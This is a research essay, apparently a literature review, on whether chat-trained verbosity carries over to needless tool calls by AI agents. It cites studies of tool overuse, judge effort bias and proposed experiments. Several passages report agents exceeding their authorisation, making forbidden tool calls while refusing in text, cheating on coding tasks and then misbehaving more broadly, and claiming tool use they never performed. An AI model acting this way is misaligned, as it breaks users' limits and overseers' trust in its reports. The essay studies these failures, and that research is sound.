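Traits differ in how far they spread. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give either unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, then measured how often the trait appeared in that subject and in others. They converted each rate to a position on the normal distribution's scale (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 16% becomes −1). Plotted against each other, the converted rates for trained and untrained subjects fell close to a straight line. With a slope of 0.5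 and an intercept of −1, for example, raising the trait from 50% to 84% in the trained subject would raise it from 16% to 31% elsewhere.

The models were about as sycophantic in new subjects as in the one they had trained on, while unsafe advice spread less readily. The sycophancy result slightly supports carry-over, since padding seems more like flattery than like dangerous advice. But the study tested only written answers to questions, and its main lesson is that researchers have to measure the spread of each trait separately.

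The distance from chat to tool use is a bigger obstacle. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, showed that a fine-tuned model misbehaves less on prompts that are further from its training data, as measured in the original model's activations. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Converting the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, paired each of three subjects with each of four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. Moving from explaining a date bug to running commands that fix it keeps the subject but changes both the task and the format, so based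 on these results, spread should be weakest there.

Intuition is a poor guide to how far a trained behaviour will carry over. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to find 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that changed a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. When machine-learning researchers tried to identify a behaviour that a dataset induced, they were right 63% of the time on a sample of 64 datasets, where guessing would have scored 50%. This result should lower confidence both that verbosity bias carries over to agents' actions and that it doesn't. The size of the collection doesn't show how often training has side effects, because the search kept only datasets that had them. Published examples of emergent misalignment have a milder form of the same problem, since researchers rarely publish a paper about a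 narrow dataset that changes nothing beyond the behaviour it trains.

Even a real effect might not last until release. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and developers train their agents on far more than 200 examples of agent work. But Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements from documents and high-quality chat data survived later reinforcement learning.

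Agent training can also produce unnecessary tool calls without any preference for long prose. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes a model that had almost lost the ability to use general tools after specialising in mathematical proofs. Training on a small amount of tool-use data from the proof assistant Lean restored this ability, but the model then did poorly on requests that needed no tool. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that every training example contained a tool call.

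### What would refute carry-over

Making a wordy model write shorter text is a weak way to refute carry-over, because its habit of expansive action may remain. A more informative test would take a model that has had no preference training, make its text longer, and check whether its actions also become more expansive.

Researchers could train three copies of a model on chat data alone. In the first copy's data, the preferred answers would be padded but show no extra work. In the second's, they would show superfluous checks but be no longer than the rejected answers. The third copy's pairs would differ in neither respect. All three would then get the same tools, the same harness and a set of tasks like the date bug. If the first copy wrote twice as much as the third but made no more tool calls, touched no more files and widened no more tasks, the claim that *length* carries over would be false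 for that model. If the second copy also acted like the third, the claim that thoroughness carries over would be false too. Researchers could also train a fourth copy on the ethical-advice data and test it for harmful actions, to see whether the set-up can detect effects of chat training on tool use.

Checkpoints saved during the same training would provide a second test. If carry-over works anything like the traits that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, expansive action should rise steadily as messages lengthen. If it stayed flat across a wide range of lengths, that would be hard to reconcile with carry-over. If it fell, as in Kong and colleagues' maths experiment, text training would be having the opposite effect on action to the one carry-over predicts.

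Some tests of carry-over need no new training. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, scored 80 models on a "talkative" factor in their language and on "planful" and "deliberate" factors in their actions, but they derived the two sets of factors separately. It would be easy to compare talkativeness with the number of surplus actions in the same runs. A correlation would be weak evidence for carry-over because it could have many causes, but finding none would be modest evidence against it.

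*Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports more laziness and shortcuts after training that penalised length, which is at least the direction we would expect if verbosity bias carried over to actions. Developers could test this better with the checkpoints they already have. If their models begin to take unnecessary actions only after training on agent tasks, and do so equally whether or not the earlier chat training rewarded long answers, the chat training is not the cause.

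## The case that they are separate habits

Nobody appears to have published the full argument for separate habits either, but researchers have tested several parts of it. The argument rests on three claims: first, what a model learns in chat often doesn't carry over to its tool calls; second, training on agent tasks can produce unnecessary calls even if the model has no preference for long text; and third, later training can correct an agent's actions without changing its prose, because actions use resources and return results, while padding does neither.

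### What a model learns in chat may not reach its tool calls

Verbosity bias can carry over to agents only if a model keeps a tendency it learned while answering questions once a harness gives it tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats the same kind of transfer as an unproven assumption of safety training, where developers hope that good behaviour will persist once the model has tools.

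In at least one case, safety training on chat did not fully carry over to agentic tasks. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. They then gave it standard RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misbehaviour fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic ones.

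The 70% figure is the worst result among several evaluations. The test was also hard for chat training, because the model had already learned to cheat on coding tasks and the safety training had to remove that habit without including any coding tasks. A preference for long answers would not have to replace an existing habit if the model learned it before its agent training.

Dubiński and colleagues produced a similar split using text alone. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat. The model gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when instructed to format its answers as Python strings. So a small share of chat data fixed its behaviour in chat but not on prompts that looked like code. In another run, they trained the model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 chat examples, and the rate with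 the same formatting instructions was only 0.41%. The effects of chat training can evidently carry over to prompts that don't look like chat if there is enough of it, or if it comes last.

Refusals allow a closer comparison, because researchers can make much the same request with and without tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets and gave them to five open models, using fixed rules to determine whether a tool call was unsafe. The models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. With tools, they made an unsafe call on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same refusal rate in chat (75% and 76%), but with tools Qwen made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused and Llama on 23%. The prompts for the tool setting also mentioned the tools by name,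 so the wording may explain some of the difference between chat and tool use.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found the same mismatch within single runs of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even when the instructions stressed authorisation and privacy, 219 of about 4,500 runs contained a forbidden tool call and ended with a message refusing the request. They scored only the last message, so in some of these runs the model may have looked at the data first and then decided to refuse. They also cite Xu and colleagues, who compared models' words and deeds in text-only scenarios and concluded that "alignment only on words or deeds poorly influences the other".

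These results are compatible with partial transfer. Gupta and colleagues looked for the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and is associated with refusal. In three of the five models, the direction was much the same with and without tools, but the signal along it was weaker with them. In the other two, the directions differed substantially. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in the fifth, mostly because the model then made no call at all.

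That last detail supports the case for carry-over, because a signal taken from chat affected whether the model acted, though it did little to make the remaining calls safer. Cartagena and Teixeira likewise found that most of the difference between models came from how readily they used tools. Under neutral instructions, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs, compared with only 7% for DeepSeek V3.2. Among runs with at least one call, all six models were about equally unsafe. To carry over, verbosity would only need to change how readily a model acts, whereas a refusal also requires the model to recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar format. Failed refusals are therefore an imperfect guide to whether a habit of writing too much would carry over.

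Kutasov and colleagues' ethical-advice chats also changed what Claude did with tools. Overall, the evidence suggests that tendencies learned in chat reach tool use weakly and unevenly. That is a reason to expect any carry-over to be smaller than the verbosity it came from, but not to rule it out.

### Outcome rewards can produce needless calls

For the second claim, there are experiments that count tool calls during training. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve competition maths problems with a Python interpreter. They first fine-tuned it on examples of tool use, then trained it with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Tool-call turns per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

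Some of the extra calls were presumably useful. Averaged over three benchmarks, the trained model scored 51.9%, while the original model scored 24.7%. Zeng and colleagues continued training it to find out how many calls it needed, using a reward that took 0.05 points off a correct answer for each call. Tool-call turns fell from 6.83 to 2.77 during training. On the three benchmarks they fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while accuracy dropped by about one percentage point, so roughly two-thirds of the calls had contributed almost nothing to accuracy. The new runs also compared 32 attempts at each problem instead of 16, but the penalty is the more likely cause of the drop in calls, because separate runs with groups of 8, 16 and 32 attempts all averaged about five calls.

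Zeng and colleagues explain the result with a simple inequality. A call is worth making when

increase in the chance of a right answer > extra cost of the call / reward for a right answer

If a right answer earns 1 point in training and each tool call deducts 0.05, a call raises the expected score only if it increases the chance of being right by more than five percentage points. Without the deduction, any increase raises the expected score, so the model has an incentive to check its arithmetic a fifth time even if doing so helps only slightly.

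The inequality does not explain every needless call. If a call adds nothing, an outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models also misjudge what they can do without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without them. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on pairs of runs in which the preferred run made few calls cut its calls by 82.8% and raised its accuracy by about three points. A model that underestimates its own ability could overuse tools whether or not it writes long answers.

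Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, started from the same Qwen model and looked for tool calls that the task did not warrant. Their training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from Python. In one run, every factual question included a line resembling a web-index reference. When they later added that line to school maths problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the line.

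Training on final answers does not correct this habit, because the model can ignore the search results and still solve the problem. Yang and colleagues therefore had another AI model judge whether each call was necessary, and deducted 0.5 points for each unnecessary one. The search rate on the maths problems with the added line fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

In another control, they put lines that looked like code on the factual questions instead. Unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points, so the line had to suggest searching to have a large effect. Lines attached to the maths problems had little effect on unnecessary Python calls, perhaps because the model barely improved at maths during training and so had not learned to use Python reliably. Each result comes from one short training run.

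The most important control for the separation argument is the model trained on the same questions without the added line. Its calls also carried no penalty, yet it made unnecessary searches on fewer than 4% of maths problems. The lack of a penalty allows a habit to persist, but something else has to start it. In this experiment a misleading pattern in the data started it, and an earlier preference for visible effort might do the same.

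Reinforcement learning doesn't always increase tool use. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) reports that code blocks per response fell from 4.4 to about 3.5 in one model and rose from 1.9 to about 2.7 in another. An increase is evidence of overuse only if the model could have done as well with fewer calls. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), calls rose from below one per attempt to about one, while accuracy on arithmetic puzzles improved.

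All of these experiments count extra steps on short questions, which is different from rewriting a module that nobody mentioned. Two other causes produce behavior closer to that, and one is the wording of the instructions. Cartagena and Teixeira included legitimate requests in their tests, and models made a forbidden call in 1.8% of those runs under neutral instructions and in 7.7% when the instructions encouraged proactive tool use. In one of the legitimate tasks, the user wanted to check a single logging setting. DeepSeek V3.2 retrieved it, then made a second call that read the entire configuration.

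The other cause of expansive action is a reward for getting more done. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes training tasks that an agent could finish within the rules but where it could gain by exceeding its authorisation. Violations sometimes became frequent even when such tasks were a minority of the training data, and they spread to new tasks. This did not require a grader that preferred long answers.

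### Correcting actions without changing prose

The argument's third claim is that later training will treat the two habits differently, even if a model leaves early training with both. An agent that reruns the test suite four times uses up time and receives a result after each run, whereas it receives no result from adding a redundant paragraph to its closing message.

Unnecessary tool calls can also lower a model's score. Zeng and colleagues found that using tools made Qwen3-8B less accurate on problems it solved more than about 80% of the time without them. They attribute the drop to the extra text that calls add to the model's context. A reward for correct answers should therefore discourage some needless calls, but it doesn't discourage a superfluous paragraph after the right answer.

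The contrast between actions and prose is imperfect. Padding uses tokens, which developers sometimes penalize too. Some actions return nothing new, such as opening a file that the agent has already read. Results can also lead to more work, as when a test suite turns up an unrelated failure for the agent to fix. Even so, actions and prose are under different pressures, and the argument depends only on that difference.

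There is good evidence that training can correct actions. Both penalties on needless calls worked with little or no loss of accuracy, but neither team measured whether the model's prose also became shorter. If it did, a common tendency would be a plausible explanation. If its length stayed the same, the case for separate habits would be much stronger. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as wordy but careful about scope, which fits the idea of separate habits.

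Developers may also be able to correct a habit but not do so in practice. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained models on preferred and rejected runs of simulated tool-use tasks. The effects of safety training largely persisted through later training for helpfulness. An early tendency may likewise survive later training that does not target it. Plaut also found that training for both goals at once only moved agents to another point on the same trade-off between them, even though the data included runs that did well on both. However, the safety and helpfulness training both used agent tasks, so the experiment does not show whether a tendency learned in chat would last as long.

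### What a second cause leaves open

If outcome rewards alone can produce needless calls, carry-over is not needed to explain them, though it could still add to them. The two main experiments do not quite establish that outcome rewards are enough, because both used models that had already had preference training. Yang and colleagues note that Alibaba had tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLHF, and Zeng and colleagues started from the same model and its 3- and 32-billion-parameter versions. In either experiment, preference training could have supplied a tendency that the later training strengthened.

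*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) comes closest to removing this doubt. It started from Qwen2.5 base models, which had received no preference training, and gave them no examples of tool use. Rewarded only for correct answers, the models learned to run code, and their responses grew longer. But the average number of code calls often settled between one and two per response, even when the limit was higher. More than 90% of the correct answers that used code ran it only once.

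Zeng and colleagues later tested a 7-billion-parameter model from this work on easy school maths problems. It made 0.21 tool calls per problem, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no further training, made 1.03. So an outcome reward taught a model without preference training to use tools, but apparently not to overuse them much. This counts against the separation argument, although it isn't a clean test of preference training. The Instruct model had also been through supervised fine-tuning, and either that or its different response to the prompt could explain the gap.

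Earlier training can matter even when a later reward has the most influence on behaviour. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) points out that a model learning from its own attempts can reinforce only behaviour it already produces. In one test environment, two 7-billion-parameter base models learned to exploit the reward in harmful ways, while some safety-trained chat models of the same size showed little or no such behaviour. By the same reasoning, a model that had learned to show effort would run superfluous checks more often, giving outcome training more of them to reinforce.

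Carry-over could therefore add needless calls directly, or it could supply behaviour for later training to amplify. The invented numbers below show how many needless calls per task a model might make after later agent training in each case:

| Earlier chat training | Later training with free calls | Later training with penalized calls |
|---|---|---|
| Concise answers preferred | 4 | 1 |
| Padded answers preferred, separate habits | 4 | 1 |
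| Padded answers preferred, carry-over adds calls | 6 | 3 |
| Padded answers preferred, later training amplifies carry-over | 8 | 1 |

Separate habits and amplified carry-over both predict one call in the last column, so a penalty that nearly eliminates needless calls fits either explanation. To distinguish them, researchers could add a stage to the test proposed earlier, giving copies of a model that differ only in their chat training the same agent training, with no penalty for calls. No published experiment appears to have varied both stages.

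## Whether graders of agent work also reward extra steps

An agent could learn to do too much from its agent training alone. Developers often train agents on scores for whole runs, and if the people or models giving those scores favor runs with extra steps, the agent learns to take extra steps. This is the shared-cause explanation for agents that do too much.

The simple equation for a reward model's score extends to agents with one more term:

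score = quality + *a* × length + *b* × extra steps

Carry-over requires a positive *a* in chat and some way for the resulting habit to spread to tool calls. The shared-cause view requires graders of agent runs to have a positive *b*. To measure *b*, researchers need pairs of runs that reach the same result with about the same amount of text, where one run includes steps the task did not need. The grader also has to see the steps, because someone who reads only the closing message can reward an agent only for the checks it reports, whether or not it ran them.

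### AI judges of agent runs

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on AI judges. The researchers built Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of agent runs, each pair with the same request and tools. Most of the runs were ordinary attempts by various models, and the rest contained planted faults. A panel of AI judges scored each run from 1 to 5 against a rubric. The researchers then paired a high-scoring run with a lower-scoring one and kept the pair only if a separate AI comparison confirmed the order.

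In 275 of the pairs, the tools were irrelevant to the request or the tool the user needed did not exist. A good agent should then answer directly or admit that it can't help. Two people independently chose the better run in 80 of these pairs and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 21 judges and reward models tested did much less well, with accuracy ranging from 50.45% for a small Llama model, about what guessing would give, to 75.55% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 scored 69.73%.

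Wang and colleagues examined the judges' mistakes and described a pattern they call "Effort Bias". Judges often marked down an efficient, direct answer and preferred a run with unnecessary tool calls, as if they had learned that "more tool usage equals more helpfulness". This would be almost an exact counterpart of verbosity bias.

However, this description is qualitative and doesn't include a rate. The accuracy figures can't provide one, because the rejected runs had several kinds of fault. The most common was tool hallucination, in which an agent claims to have used a tool it never called. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 60%, so it got the equivalent of 110 pairs wrong, but the score doesn't show how many of those errors involved a needless call.

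Hallucinated calls also raise a different problem. If a judge prefers a run because the agent wrote "I checked the database" when it hadn't, the judge is rewarding claimed effort, which is closer to verbosity than to expansive action.

The strongest feature of the test is its control for length. The preferred runs averaged 1,363 tokens and the rejected runs 1,358, of which about 1,000 were tool descriptions common to both. A general preference for longer input therefore can't explain most of the errors. If the effort bias is real, it looks like a preference for tool use itself, which is *b* and not *a*. However, the same control prevents the benchmark from showing whether the judges with the most length bias in text also have the most effort bias.

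Two other error patterns are consistent with a preference for activity. Judges tended to reward an agent for retrying a failed call without changing anything, even when the retry could not work. When a user changed the request midway, weaker judges often preferred the run that completed the original plan. The results on planning tasks fit less well. The rejected runs in those tasks mainly suffered from redundant calls and partly finished work, yet several judges picked the better run in more than 80% of the easy single-turn pairs. A strong preference for extra calls should have lowered that figure, unless the judges were mostly noticing the unfinished work.

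*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a cleaner test. Its software takes a correct run, appends repeated steps that add nothing, and shows a judge the two versions in both orders. The judge's trajectory-length bias is the share of comparisons in which it picks the padded run. The software can also pad text by repeating sentences, so a researcher could measure both biases in the same judge.

So far KC has reported results only for text, not for padded agent runs, and from a single judge, a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge usually didn't favor text padded with repetition. With ten reference answers and 40 comparisons per language, it chose the padded text in 7.5% of comparisons in English (3 of 40), 17.5% in both Arabic and Swahili (7 of 40 each), and 25% in Hindi (10 of 40).

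Running both tests on a few dozen judges would cost little and would show whether the judges that overrate padded text also overrate padded runs. If they do, the same bias could plausibly explain both. But weak judges may miss faults of every kind, so the comparison would have to be among judges that are about equally good at spotting the other errors that BabelJudge plants, such as a wrong value in a tool call. Repeated steps are also easy to notice. An agent that fixes the `parse_date` bug and then runs a second, slightly different test is a harder case, and probably a more realistic one.

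### Judges and developers disagree about "more"

A grader could also prefer more of one thing and less of another. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of 13 AI judges with those of developers choosing between two pieces of AI output. They used about 500 pairs from each of three settings: chat about code, autocompletion, and edits to a highlighted block of code. A language model rated which output in each pair did better on each of a list of qualities. The researchers then fitted one regression to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, to see how much weight the developers and each judge gave to those qualities.

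In chat, the judges preferred longer explanations of code, while the developers preferred shorter ones. In edits, the judges gave explicitness and clarity less weight than the developers did. Mittal and colleagues think the judges were checking whether the edit made the requested change correctly and minimally, while the developers treated the edit as a chance to improve the code.

So the judges leaned towards more in prose and less in code, while the developers leaned towards less in prose and more in code. This is limited evidence against the idea that graders have a general preference for more. A clearer edit isn't necessarily a larger one, and the explanation in terms of minimal changes is an interpretation of the regression weights. The judges also predicted the developers' choices of edits poorly. The best judge matched them only 56% of the time, even after the researchers discarded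 every verdict that flipped when the two edits swapped places. The comparison also used single edits, so it concerns the breadth of a change and not the number of steps.

### What people reward

People reward visible signs of effort in at least one setting. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,650 votes from users who compared answers by two models with web search. In a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for features of the answers, length had a coefficient of 0.334 and the number of citations had one of 0.209. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage on the study's normalized scale raises the chance of winning to about 58% for length and 55% for citations.

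Many of those citations did not support the claims beside them. In a subset of about 800 conversations, the coefficient for irrelevant citations was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.29 for citations that supported the claim. Users seem to have rewarded citations without checking them. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to give higher scores for citations, and an agent has to search for sources or invent them to supply those citations.

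Miroyan and colleagues also entered one model, with and without web search, in a general chat arena with inline citations turned off. Over 544 comparisons, users preferred the version with search 26% of the time and the version without it 28% of the time, and called the rest ties. The version with search won on factual questions, where looking things up helps. Users therefore rewarded search for better facts, but without citations, the most obvious sign of a search, they showed no sign of rewarding it for its own sake. Within the search arena, reasoning models tended to win more often although they cited fewer sources than comparable models. All the results on length and citations are correlations, so some other property of well-cited answers may account for part of the preference.

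When people can read the whole run, they don't seem to like extra steps. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, had agents book car journeys for simulated users in Chinese. Annotators then read pairs of full transcripts in which both agents had succeeded at the same task, and chose the more efficient one. The researchers had measured how many tool calls and messages human support workers needed for each task, and counted anything above that as excess. From 320 of these judgements they estimated a cost for each run:

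cost = *a* × excess tool calls + *b* × excess messages to the user

Here *a* and *b* are penalties, unrelated to the letters in the earlier equation. Both were positive, and the penalty for a message was about twice that for a tool call. An extra message makes the user read and reply, whereas an extra call may have checked something useful, such as the travel time to another pickup point.

On 80 further judgements about new tasks, the formula predicted 90.6% of choices when the runs differed in their number of messages. When the runs differed only in tool calls, it did no better than chance, and the annotators agreed with each other least. People evidently have no settled view of extra calls and have to look at what each one was for. The result doesn't rule out a preference for runs that show more effort, because Han and colleagues asked which run was more *efficient*, and an annotator might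 call a run inefficient but still trust its result more.

Results were similarly mixed in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), where annotators judged preference rather than efficiency. They saw conversations with different amounts of time since the last tool call and decided whether the agent should answer directly or call the tool again. They confidently favoured a direct answer in many cases and a new call in many others, and agreed closely with one another. However, they were choosing the agent's next action, not grading finished runs.

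Human reviewers of real software provide a looser check. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) covers 31,268 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by agents and 6,135 by people. Pull requests with more commits (separately saved steps of a change) were less likely to be accepted. This may be weak evidence of what reviewers prefer, because hard tasks need more commits and a reviewer who dislikes a change often asks for another round of work.

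In psychology experiments, Kruger and colleagues (2004) found that people rated a poem or painting more highly when told it had taken longer to make, a tendency they called the effort heuristic. Adams and colleagues (2021) found that people asked to improve an object, text or plan tended to add something and overlook solutions that removed something. If graders of agent work share these habits, they will give credit for long runs and fail to notice when an agent should have removed something. Neither set of experiments involved agents, and participants in the first learned how much effort the work took from a label, much as a user learns it from an agent's closing message.

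Agents seem to delete less than people do. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) compared agents with mathematicians who write proofs in a form that a computer can check. Across nine projects, the people were between 8 and 86 times as likely as the agents to remove a definition. This could be because graders overlook deletions or because agents are unsure what is safe to remove. The agents also added fewer definitions than the people did, so they had not simply learned to add. Their edits to existing definitions were larger than the people's.

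### From a biased grader to a busier agent

Even a grader that strongly favours extra steps can change an agent's behaviour only if a developer trains the agent on the grader's scores. The agent must also produce some padded runs during training, so that there is something to reinforce, and the gain in score must outweigh whatever the rest of the reward deducts for using more resources.

If a run with eight redundant calls beat an otherwise equal run in 60% of comparisons, the gap between their scores under the Bradley-Terry model would be 0.41 points, or about 0.05 points per redundant call. Deducting 0.05 points per call on the same scale would cancel the gap. Without a deduction, training would magnify the preference for extra calls, as it does a preference for length in text. For a commercial agent, outsiders do not know the grader's bias or the deduction.

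A judge can also affect what users receive without any further training of the agent. Wang and colleagues had an agent make four attempts at each task in a tool-use benchmark, then let a judge choose the best one. With Qwen-Plus as the judge, the agent's score rose from 48.7 to 55.1. They did not report the number of tool calls, but the same set-up would give a quick measure of effort bias by showing how often the judge chose the attempt with more calls when several reached the same result.

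There is better evidence for the last link, from incentive to behaviour. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about images and can search the web. When its training reward gave credit for the process as well as the answer, the agent learned to search on roughly 100% of questions, whether or not searching helped. Another version multiplied the reward by 0.9 if the agent used any tool, and that agent searched too little on hard questions. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) reports a failure similar to the first in a run that rewarded tool calls for having a suitable goal, regardless of what information they returned. Late in training, the reward for the process kept rising while the reward for correct answers collapsed. The paper links this to excessive calling.

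Some developers deliberately reward extra steps. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains a research agent with a bonus that grows with the number of tool calls, up to 30. The paper warns that an unconditional bonus could encourage redundant searches, and its bonus is multiplied by the answer's score, so a wrong answer earns none. But an agent that has already found the right answer can still earn more by searching again, as long as it avoids the separate penalty for repetitive runs, and this can happen even if the grader is unbiased.

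Other graders reward restraint. *ARCHER* (2026) trains small models to use a calculator, and takes 0.2 off a tool score of 1 if the model uses the calculator on a problem that doesn't need it. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a benchmark for coding agents, has a "taste judge" that scores how minimal a change is, along with other qualities. Yang and colleagues' judge, which also rewarded restraint, almost eliminated unnecessary searches. Whether a grader rewards extra steps thus depends partly on what its developer asks for, and could easily differ between two products from the same company.

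In all of these training runs, the researchers deliberately rewarded or penalized tool use. Nobody appears to have shown that an ordinary judge's unintended bias toward extra steps is strong enough to make an agent take more of them. To test this, researchers could train one copy of an agent with an ordinary judge and a second copy with a version of that judge taught to prefer the shorter of two runs with the same result. If the second copy took fewer steps but its messages stayed as long as before, the judge's bias toward extra steps would be a cause of expansive action in its own right. If both copies took the same number of steps, the effort bias that Wang and colleagues describe would be a flaw in evaluation with little effect on training.

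## Whether models that write more also act more

Wordier models would be expected to take more needless actions whether verbosity bias carries over to actions or a shared cause produces both behaviors, so a correlation across models could not distinguish between these explanations. Something unrelated to graders, such as a setting that makes a model work harder, could also increase both wordiness and needless actions.

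Comparing runs of a single model can show whether text and action increase together or whether one replaces the other. Every run comes from the same training, so differences between runs can't be used to identify the effects of that training.

Acting more also makes an agent write more, which complicates comparisons of words and actions within the same runs. Suppose an agent fixing the `parse_date` bug writes 20 words before each tool call and a 40-word closing message. A run with 4 calls contains 120 words, and a run with 12 calls contains 280. Words and calls are perfectly correlated even though the agent's style is the same in both runs. To avoid this problem, researchers could measure a model's wordiness on ordinary chat questions, without tools, and count its needless actions on a separate set of agent tasks.

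### Long messages and terse code

An agent can write too much in one kind of output and too little in another within the same run. The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*, a summary of OpenAI's guide to the model, describes this in the code editor Cursor, one of the first products to test GPT-5 (released in August 2025). GPT-5 at first wrote overly detailed status messages, while the code in its tool calls was too terse, sometimes with single-letter variable names. Cursor's developers set the model's general verbosity to low and told it to write more fully in code, which gave them short messages and readable code.

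The same network writes both the messages and the code, so if training had taught GPT-5 to produce more tokens wherever it could, its code should have been long-winded too. The pattern looks more like a preference about the prose that users read, which is roughly what one would expect if graders had mostly judged prose. But terse code doesn't show that an agent acts with restraint, since it can use single-letter variable names and still rewrite nine files.

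Cursor also found that GPT-5 made too many tool calls when given prompts that had worked well with earlier models, because those prompts told it to be extra thorough. Once the developers toned down these instructions, the model became better at deciding when to rely on its own knowledge. Long messages and excessive tool calls therefore appeared in the same product, but the calls had a separate, obvious cause. GPT-5 also asked unnecessary follow-up questions, writing more when it could have acted.

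This is one company's account of tuning its product, and it gives no counts of words or calls. OpenAI's later advice still treats verbosity and action separately. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends starting with a low verbosity setting for concise replies, and tells developers of coding agents to specify when the agent should delegate, what tests they expect and when it should ask for help. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as wordy but careful about scope. This is a clearer example of a model having one trait without the other, because it concerns what the agent does and not just how it writes code.

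### Reasoning in place of action

An agent can also write instead of acting. After editing `parse_date`, it could run the tests, or it could stop after reasoning that they would pass. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice in 19 models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It defines overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should get feedback from its environment.

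The study used 3,908 runs on SWE-bench Verified, all in the same harness, OpenHands. Claude Sonnet 3.5 read each run, without being told whether the fix had worked, and scored it from 0 to 10 for overthinking. Four experts scored 20 of the runs, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, averaged 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the other models. Models with higher scores also fixed fewer bugs.

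This seems to show that models trained to write at length act less, the opposite of what carry-over predicts. However, the score doesn't measure how much an agent acts. It rises, for example, when an agent issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for each result, so an agent could score high while doing a great deal.

The overthinking score also does not rise with the amount of text. Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 at two settings for reasoning effort. The high setting uses more reasoning tokens but had a lower average overthinking score, 2.43 compared with 2.77 at the low setting. (They describe the gap as 35%, but these averages differ by only 14%.) In this one model, more reasoning was associated with slightly less neglect of the environment.

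The harness mattered much more. When o1 at high effort used its built-in format for tool calls instead of a text format explained in the prompt, its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and the share of bugs it fixed rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. The drop in overthinking is about as large as the average gap between reasoning models and other models. Cuadron and colleagues point out that the tool-call format may not be the whole explanation, because a similar change on another benchmark raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%.

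Capability matters too, since smaller models overthought more whether or not they were reasoning models. At 32 billion parameters, a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same Qwen family had nearly the same overthinking scores, 2.28 and 2.31. The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models therefore depends partly on which models are compared.

Even a clear trade-off between reasoning and action would be weak evidence about verbosity bias, because long reasoning comes largely from outcome rewards. A model can also reason at length and still send the user a short reply.

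The relation between thinking and tool use differs among newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says the model tends to favour reasoning over tool calls and that this usually gives better results, so favouring reasoning isn't always a fault. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes nearly the reverse, a model that is less likely to use tools or consider searching when thinking is switched off.

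### Calls the model described but never made

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most dramatic example of text replacing action. The paper tests whether models know when they need a tool, using 18 small simulated environments with three levels of difficulty each. For example, an easy history question asks when humans first landed on the Moon, while a hard one asks for the date of a fictional treaty that appears only in the tool's database.

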